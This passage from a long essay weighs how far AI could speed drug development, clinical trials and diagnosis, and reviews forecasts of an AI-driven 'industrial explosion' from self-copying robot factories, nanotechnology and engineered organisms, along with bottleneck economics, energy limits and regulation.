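BigHat Biosciences used Claude alongside an automated laboratory and tested about 1,010 versions of its molecules in ten weeks. The best versions bound their targets more than ten times as strongly as the originals. Ordinary robots and cell cultures made the samples, so existing equipment already does some of what a nanofactory might have done at this step.

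These savings come mostly from the early steps. According to *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), from the investors' blog LifeSciVC, discovery takes about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. If AI eliminated the time spent on discovery but didn't shorten trials, the total would fall from about 11.5 years to about 7.5.

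Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, forecasts that new AI models could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He also thinks better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. A company would then need about six candidates for each successful drug instead of twelve or thirteen, which might be worth more than the time saved.

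### How short a trial could be

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to detect so small a benefit. As a rule,

number of patients needed ∝ 1 / (size of the effect)².

Suppose 1% of people develop a certain disease each year. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to show reliably in one year that a drug prevents a fifth of cases. If the drug prevented every case, 1,000 in each group would be enough, because about ten people on the placebo would fall ill and nobody on the drug would. If the drug had no effect, that result would happen by luck in only about one in a thousand trials.

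Amodei cites the example of the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish.

His whole forecast depends on this. With today's trials, each round of development takes 11.5 years, so researchers get eight or nine rounds in a century, each building on the last. To fit these into ten years, each round would have to take about 14 months.

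A trial of a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients, but it doesn't always take less time. The melanoma vaccine made no visible difference for six months. Alzheimer's drugs are harder to test because the damage probably begins many years before the symptoms. A drug that prevents the disease perfectly might look useless in a one-year trial, since everyone who developed symptoms that year would have had the disease before the trial began.

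Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it. He thinks they most need a reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing, so they can judge a drug without waiting for people to die. But they would first have to show that the measure predicts how long people live.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. One sceptic told the Israeli business site CTech that even with many new drugs, a company still has to find the right dose, patients and combination with other drugs. AI can suggest all three, but only testing in patients can show whether its suggestions are right.

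Kurzweil hopes to avoid the problem by replacing trials with simulations, though he concedes that the simulations would first need much more laboratory data. People disagree about how much of that data exists, even for cancer. Fidji Simo, who co-founded a company that collects data on chronic disease, is optimistic about cancer because decades of research have produced large collections of genomes, scans and patient outcomes. Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* also reports her view that missing data is often a bigger obstacle than regulation.

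Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* is more pessimistic. Cancer researchers have nothing like the collection of protein shapes that AlphaFold was trained on, and much of the data "has to be grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging."

Existing records may be enough for an AI to find better drug targets and match patients to drugs, but they can't show how a drug that nobody has taken will affect people.

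### AI-designed drugs in patients

The most advanced evidence from patients is for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI software to choose the target and design the drug. Dubach notes in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that the drug had positive results in a mid-stage trial, and *Nature Medicine* published those results in June 2025.

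That trial gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, on average, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. The result suggests that an AI-designed drug can help people, but it falls well short of a cure.

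No AI-discovered drug had completed human trials and won approval by May 2026, according to Fortune's *Perceptic, a startup automating drug discovery end to end for big pharma* (2026). This is weak evidence of how good the newest systems are, because a drug that entered trials in 2023 was discovered with software from about 2020. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, was aiming to start its first trials in late 2026.

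In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) reports that in August Amodei called this failure the fairest criticism of the industry, including his own company.

### What better diagnosis can do

AI has done much better at diagnosis. In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A group of 21 doctors got about 20% right. But the doctors could not use textbooks or search engines or consult colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out.

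In a later Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the physicians had reference materials. The AI still got 83% of very hard simulated cases correct, compared with 36% for the physicians. However, simulated patients don't get worse while waiting for a test, as real patients can.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real patients. An OpenAI model matched or beat doctors in many tests, including on cases from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly suggested that lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, had inflamed a patient's heart. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, recommends using such systems for second opinions until researchers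 have tested them on patients during treatment.

The benefit of a correct diagnosis depends on the treatment available. If doctors correctly diagnose 40 out of 100 patients and can cure half of those, raising correct diagnoses to 80 would raise cures from 20 to 40 without new drugs or machinery. For a disease with no cure, such as lupus, better diagnosis would not produce any cures, although it may lead to better care.

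### "Relics of the past"

In November 2026, during Anthropic's initial public offering, Amodei told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade", according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness.

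The ten-year timeline matches the essay's schedule if powerful AI has already arrived, but it omits the essay's exceptions. In 2024 Amodei thought some cancers might persist and existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse, and he predicted only better treatment for heart disease. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei*, objected that cancer is more than one disease and called the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy".

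Dave Ricks, CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, found the vision appealing but unlikely. IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026) reports that he cited large gaps in biological knowledge and companies' continued need for randomised human trials to get reliable evidence. He expected AI to bring steady, gradual progress.

Ricks's second reason can be put into figures. If trials take the average time, a treatment must enter its first human trial by about May 2029 to finish by November 2036. Anthropic's own muscular dystrophy treatment, which is for one rare disease, would finish only a few months before that, in mid-2036, after starting at the end of 2028. A few outstanding drugs might move much faster, but for all four groups of diseases to disappear by November 2036, such drugs would have to be typical, and doctors would have to get them to nearly everyone.

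### Repairs that may need molecular machines

All these limits would also slow medical nanorobots, which would need their own trials. But drugs and cell therapies may be unable to fulfill some promises, no matter how capable the AI that designs them.

Ageing looks like one of these. Random damage builds up differently in each of the body's tens of trillions of cells, so no single drug could correct all of it. Drexler's repair machines would treat each cell separately.

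For many tissues, doctors could replace cells instead of repairing them. A laboratory can pick one healthy cell, check its DNA and grow billions of copies. Bone marrow transplants already replace the cells that make a patient's blood, and stem cells might do the same for other organs.

Replacing cells works badly in the brain. Many nerve cells last a lifetime, and memories probably depend on how particular ones connect to one another. A new cell would not have the old one's connections. Drugs might help old nerve cells maintain themselves, but repairing years of damage while keeping the connections intact seems much better suited to Drexler's machines.

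The case for molecular machines is strongest for people who are already frozen. Cryonics companies store people after death at about −196°C, hoping that doctors will one day revive them. Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to the idea and expected cell repair machines to make revival possible.

Drugs, gene editors and stem cells all depend on living cells for most of their effect. Frozen cells are inactive, and drugs can't spread through frozen tissue. If doctors warm the body first, cells damaged by ice or toxic preservatives may fall apart before any treatment can help. If they repair the damage first, an AI could work out where every molecule belongs, but they would still need tools that can move molecules in the cold.

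Jones's worry that rigid nanomachines might work only in the cold would matter least for these patients, because they are already frozen. But their tissue is far messier than the clean silicon on which researchers have placed carbon atoms.

AI might find better methods of preservation, so that future patients would need little repair, but that wouldn't help people already in storage. It could also scan a preserved brain and run it as software instead of repairing it. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within his five-to-ten-year timeframe.

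| Promise | What AI and ordinary laboratories might do | Case for molecular machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ending most infections and cancers | Better vaccines, drugs and cell therapies | Weak |
| Slowing ageing | Drugs, some of which already lengthen rats' lives | Weak |
| Renewing blood, muscle and other replaceable tissue | Stem cells and transplants | Weak |
| Curing genetic disease throughout the body | Gene editors, if they can reach enough cells | Moderate |
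| Surviving hours without a heartbeat after one injection | Hospital machines can pump blood, but an injection can't | Strong |
| Reversing ageing in the brain | Partial repair with drugs and new cells | Fairly strong |
| Reviving people who are already frozen | Perhaps uploading, but no obvious way to revive the body | Very strong |
| Restoring memories that disease has erased | Nothing, if no trace remains | None, because machines couldn't do it either |

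Genetic disease is the hardest of these to judge. A gene editor has to reach a large share of the affected cells, and the viruses and fat particles that now carry editors reach some organs much better than others. Nanorobots that could travel anywhere in the body would solve this, but so might a better virus or fat particle, which AI could help design. Amodei's doubts about diseases of the whole body are therefore a reason to want better delivery, but not necessarily machines built atom by atom.

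## Material abundance from AI, robots and factories, 2025–2026

AI might bring cheap goods sooner than cures, because goods such as shirts don't need clinical trials. Something would still have to make the goods, and in July 2000 Lorrey thought self-copying factories of ordinary size could do it. Hanson told him he was living in a fantasy world. By 2025, researchers who study advanced AI were calculating how fast such factories could multiply.

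Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, put these factories and nanotechnology into a single forecast. Both work at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They assume that AI can already do nearly all thinking work, and ask how quickly it could then expand physical production. They call the result a rough research note. It has three stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Expected speed |
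|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, with AI telling them what to do | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots that build robots and factories | Doubling in about a year |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build a wide range of things | Doubling in days or weeks |

If they are right, AI would bring a tenfold rise in output, and then yearly doubling, before anyone had a nanofactory.

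### Better directions for human workers

Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones. An AI watches everyone at once, advises each worker from moment to moment, and reorganises whole factories using what it learns. They multiply three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10.

The first number comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from comparisons between firms, in which the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The last rests on the assumption that office workers move to manual jobs once AI has taken over their own. *The Industrial Explosion* says in its summary that all this could happen within a few years.

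The threefold gain from better management is the weakest of the three numbers. Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller one in his 2026 essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An American plant that outperforms 90% of its industry gets about 50% more out of the same inputs than an average plant. Binder attributes only a third of such differences to things AI could change, such as management and research, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. That leaves a gain of about 1.17 times instead of 3, which lowers the product of the three numbers from 12 to under 5.

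Workers also need materials. A bricklayer who works ten times as fast needs ten times as many bricks, and good advice won't make a kiln fire them ten times faster. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that workers might lose some of their freedom.

### Robots that build robots

People can work only so fast, so further growth would need machines to replace them. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a large set of factories that together make all their own machines, rather than a single robot that copies itself.

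Their preferred estimate of the doubling time compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to their materials. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, replacing the stock would have taken

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

They think AI could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year. The calculation counts a dollar's worth of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar's worth of lathes. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to double along with the factories.

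They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. A simple calculation gives five months, and after corrections in both directions they estimate a year or less. Their conclusion is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled in about two.

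Binder's estimate is more thorough. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the tables with a method, devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. If there were only one kind of good, the rate would be

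growth rate = (yearly output − yearly wear) / stock of equipment,

with all output reinvested. With hundreds of industries, the calculation also has to find the mix that grows fastest, because steel mills need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machinery.

Binder assumes that machines can do every job in these industries but that technology otherwise stays as it is. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he adds the complications one at a time. These are his results for factories that run day and night with pauses for maintenance:

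| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Each row includes everything above it. The cost of robots makes little difference to the doubling time. If robots and computers cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 11 months to about 18.

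Today's economy doesn't grow this fast because there would be nobody to work in more factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Hanson's growth model gave a similar doubling time, 18 months, for the same reason. Binder gets his estimate by counting steel, electricity and machine tools.

He later found that the doubling time might fall to between four and eight months without any new inventions. An economy of robots wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs. It could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since the economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last 30 years would be a tiny part of it for nearly all that time. It could also revive old methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one. Those methods become worthwhile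 when robots supply the labour.

All these figures depend on machines being able to do every necessary job. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did little to establish how likely it was. That seems fair. Another reader, commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suspected that advanced chip production would be the hardest thing to double every year, though probably not hard enough to prevent fairly fast growth.

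Yearly doubling also couldn't start at once. As Binder explains in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the goods used to make other things. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but it would be 17% in the mix of goods that allows the fastest growth. He expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would outbid everyone else for machines and builders, so physical goods would at first become more expensive.

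### The robots of 2026

The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot, the G1, for about $13,500. Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000, but Binder puts the present cost of a full-sized humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids of any kind made by May 2025.

The small number of robots matters less than it seems to, because existing factories that make similar things could build more. If robots could increase only by copying themselves, going from 100,000 to one for every person on Earth would take about 16 doublings. Carmakers already produce about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that their factories could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. It also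 cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 make total output grow by 30% a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in

$30,000 / ($30 × 168 hours a week) ≈ 6 weeks.

If the robot did only a quarter as much work per hour as a person, it would still pay for itself in about six months. But no robot on sale can do most manual jobs at all. In August 2026, Binder gave folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what the best systems could do.

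Binder blames this on the robots' minds, not their bodies. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factory robots are stronger and more precise than any human arm, but for decades they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

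This helps to answer Fabulich's question from 2000 about why nobody leaves a pile of steel at a building site and tells robots to build a skyscraper. The robots lacked what Hanson called assembly intelligence. If AI can supply it, ordinary tools may be good enough, as Moravec hoped. But Binder may worry too little about the machinery. A person steering a robot arm for an afternoon doesn't show that the arm will survive years of rain and dust on a building site.

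### Doubling in days

Davidson and Hadshar discuss nanotechnology because they expect large robots to reach a limit on how fast they can build one another, and smaller things can copy themselves faster. They cite Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the engineering reasons, including that a small object has more surface area for its weight and so can take in material faster.

Most of Davidson and Hadshar's evidence comes from animals. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could rebuild an economy, so they look at creatures with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can then lay 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, nearly seven doublings. A rat population takes around six weeks to double.

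A fly is proof that a complicated machine with a brain can copy itself in days, but not that a machine able to make shoes and power stations can. A fly also builds itself from soft molecules in water, at room temperature, so it is weak evidence about what a nanofactory that makes diamond parts in a vacuum could do.

The other argument is that robots get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them:

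1. Robots start with a doubling time of one year.
2. Production can grow about a billionfold, from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion, before energy runs short.
3. In most industries, production must grow between tenfold and 100,000-fold for costs to fall tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the doubling time falls along with cost.
4. By the end, robots double every few days on the cautious assumption and every few hours on the middle one.

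On the most optimistic assumption, the robot population doubles in less than a second, which shows that such a long extrapolation is unreliable. No industry has followed one of these curves through a billionfold increase in robots. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that other equipment might improve more slowly and limit the growth in robots. The calculation doesn't involve placing atoms, so if it holds at all, it also holds for ordinary robots.

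Another estimate suggests that much of the speed might come without atomic precision. A commenter on the third part of Binder's series pointed out that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The commenter estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks and later build full-sized machines.

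In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks at energy, since no economy can grow faster than its power supply. He designs a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over fields and lasts only a year. The panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line would together repay the energy used to make them in about ten days. With factories and transport time included, the power supply could double in ten days to a month. Robots and chips might take longer, because their supply chains are much more complicated.

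Nanotechnology would face the same limits. A nanofactory economy would still have to store power overnight and carry it across the country, and Binder thinks that would keep its doubling time in the range of weeks. He could imagine it doubling in several days only if it did everything locally. On his figures, good conventional engineering could already cut the doubling time from a year to weeks, and molecular manufacturing might then cut it to days.

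Nobody is close to testing this, because the best atom-placing experiments of 2026 produced an X made of 18 carbon atoms. That year, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a colleague at Forethought, returned to the forecast in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and rename the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". The new name for the last stage fits Drexler's proposal better than the old one, but the animals remain the best evidence that anything complicated can copy itself that fast.

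### Engineered organisms

A reader of the 2025 essay proposed skipping nanotechnology and having AI design new organisms. Laboratories would make a few fly-like creatures, which would breed on cheap feed and then merge into large animals, much as a caterpillar's body becomes a butterfly's. These "biorobots" would build ordinary mines and factories.

The reader expected a billion tons of such cells within about 100 days. The arithmetic is correct, since growing from one gram to a billion tons takes about 50 doublings of two days each.

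Another reader objected that living material isn't scarce. Farmers leave about a billion tons of rice straw in their fields every year. The hard part would be getting a single biorobot to work. A programmer can often find and fix a fault within hours, but some faults in an organism appear only after it has grown for weeks or months. The first reader hoped that AI could develop simulations good enough to catch them, after the equivalent of one or two centuries of human research. The second reader compared this to predicting American weather after studying only British weather.

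Biology at least shows that the production side is possible, which nobody has yet shown for nanofactories. But engineered organisms would depend even more on AI, because designing an animal that turns into a bulldozer is far beyond any biologist. They might also do only part of the job. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, carry it over long distances or hold up a large structure.

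### Five years of growth

Suppose machines can do all physical work from the start, and energy use rises in step with output. People now use about 18 trillion watts. Binder's figures imply that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, or about 330 times as much.

| | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach ten times today's output | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
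| Time until panels cover all land | 8.4 years | 8.4 months |
| Output after five years, ignoring all limits | 32 times today's | About 10¹⁸ times today's |

The last figure is impossible because it would take more than 50,000 times the power of the Sun. Monthly doubling would have to stop within the first year. Yearly doubling could continue for all five years, but by then the panels would cover about a tenth of the land, nearly as much as farmers use for crops. If people consumed part of the output and production doubled only every 26 months, it would grow about fivefold in five years.

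Faster copying therefore reaches the same ceiling sooner. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Nanofactories would get there at least three years sooner, which would matter a great deal to someone who is hungry now, but doubling output every year would also be enough. Binder thinks this would be possible within about a decade of full automation, even allowing for a slow start.

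Davidson and Hadshar's ceiling of 100 trillion robots, over 12,000 per person, looks too high. They assume that each robot needs 100 watts, like a human body, and that together the robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is 10,000 trillion watts, more than Binder's panels would supply if they covered every field, forest and city, so some panels would have to float on the sea or orbit in space.

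Minerals look less restrictive. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder expects copper and nickel mines to need two or three times as much equipment per ton after several doublings. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power, at the costs he expects for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from under 11 months to about 17 or 18.

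A few materials would run short sooner. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium before the economy had grown tenfold, although seawater contains more iodine and a different design might avoid caesium. A reader of Binder's first instalment, also titled *AI Industrial Takeoff*, calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Freitas found a similar result for gold in 2000. Neither robots nor nanofactories can make these elements, or create more house sites with a view of the park.

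### The slowest task

Many economists doubt that output would grow this fast, even with extremely capable AI. Making most products takes a series of tasks, and the slowest ones, which economists call weak links, would limit total output.

Software is a good place to look for them, because programmers adopted AI early and record each step of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each one who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' work changed. For developers who adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, the totals rose as follows:

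| Measure | Times as much as without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still had to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared overall across four large app marketplaces, but the total time people spent on new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet.

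The study compares developers who chose to adopt AI with others who hadn't, so it isn't an experiment. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use and doesn't measure quality directly. Still, the gains shrink at every step towards a finished product, as the weak-link theory predicts.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, the inputs must stay in fixed proportions. At one, people keep spending the same share of their money on each, however prices change. In a simple version of their model,

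output = [s × A^r + (1 − s) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here A is how many times as much work AI does at its tasks, H is the same for people, and s is the share of costs that AI's tasks had at the start. The study puts σ at 0.25, so r is −3. If AI's tasks made up half of costs at the start, and AI does an unlimited amount of work on them while people do no more than before, output rises by only 26%. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but partly by luck, because the full model has several layers.

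Jones (2026) and an earlier paper by Aghion and colleagues, both cited by Demirer and colleagues, reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. They show that automating some tasks completely brings only a limited gain if the remaining tasks are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others. Korinek and Suh (2024) add that anything in fixed supply could also become a bottleneck.

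Binder replies that workers can move. If people must still do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can help with it, and output can grow twentyfold before anyone runs short of labour. The formula shows how much depends on this. The table assumes that AI does an unlimited amount of 95% of the work:

| | People stay in their old jobs | Everyone moves to the remaining 5% |
|---|---|---|
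| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | No gain | 20 times the output |
| The coding study's estimate (σ = 0.25) | 2.7 times | 54 times |

So the economists and Binder can both be right, depending on what the slow task is. A former lorry driver could learn within weeks to load robots, but couldn't review operating system code. Adding people won't make concrete set faster or show sooner whether a drug prevents dementia. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The coding study also covers only the first few years of these tools, and companies may need longer to reorganise around them.

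Binder also expects that someone will have automated the last few tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. This is a hope, but AI researchers' recent work gives good reason not to dismiss it.

Another reply is that some human work can stay slow without holding anything else back. Restrepo (2025), whom Demirer and colleagues also cite, separates "bottleneck" work from this "accessory" work. A steel mill doesn't need live singers, so people could keep singing for one another while steel production doubled every year. Singing might take up a growing share of spending, as Freitas expected services to, but *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) points out that an income share is a poor measure of how much people have. Output of every other good would still double every year. People have also often accepted the machine-made version eventually, buying furniture from a catalogue and listening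 to recordings instead of hiring a carpenter or a band.

Hanson's 3.5% for factory equipment likewise doesn't settle what self-copying factories are worth, because it describes what equipment earns while people do the work.

### Permits, owners and prices

Even if machines can do every task, people may not let them, or may be slow to use them. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

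The coding study fits this view, since the gains were smallest for releases. A computer can test whether a program runs, but deciding whether it is ready for customers takes judgement. Building a factory involves both kinds of task. A machine can check that a beam is level, but choosing a site means dealing with neighbours, planners and a power company.

Binder thinks regulation will slow the robots but is unlikely to stop them. If one American state bans them, investors can build next door, and if one country bans them, its rivals get richer and better armed. He regards slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which hardly matters when nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His argument about rivals is persuasive for weapons and heavy industry, because governments fear falling behind in them. It is less persuasive for housing, because a city that refuses to allow new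 flats does not put itself in military danger, and its existing homeowners may be happy with the result.

The goods might not reach everyone. Moravec worried that robots would fill warehouses with things nobody could afford. 80,000 Hours answers that more than half of Americans have over $100,000 in assets, which would grow enormously in such a boom, and that governments already tax about a quarter of GDP and redistribute most of it. That would do little for people who have no assets and live in a country without robots. Binder is more worried. Rulers have usually needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, but a government with automated factories and weapons might need neither. He compares it to a state that lives on oil money and can ignore its citizens.

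A well-meaning government would also have to know what to produce. A reader of Forethought's discussion pointed out that prices serve two purposes. They help people find the cheapest way to make a chair, which a superintelligence could probably do without them. They also show how much someone wants the chair compared with other things, which is much harder for anyone else to learn.

These delays affect nanofactories as much as robots. Suppose that robots could build a city's missing homes in three years and nanofactories could build them in three months. If the city takes ten years to approve the sites and building starts only then, families could move in after ten years and three months with nanofactories, or thirteen years with robots. If the city approves a few sites at a time over those ten years, families could move in at almost the same time with either technology.
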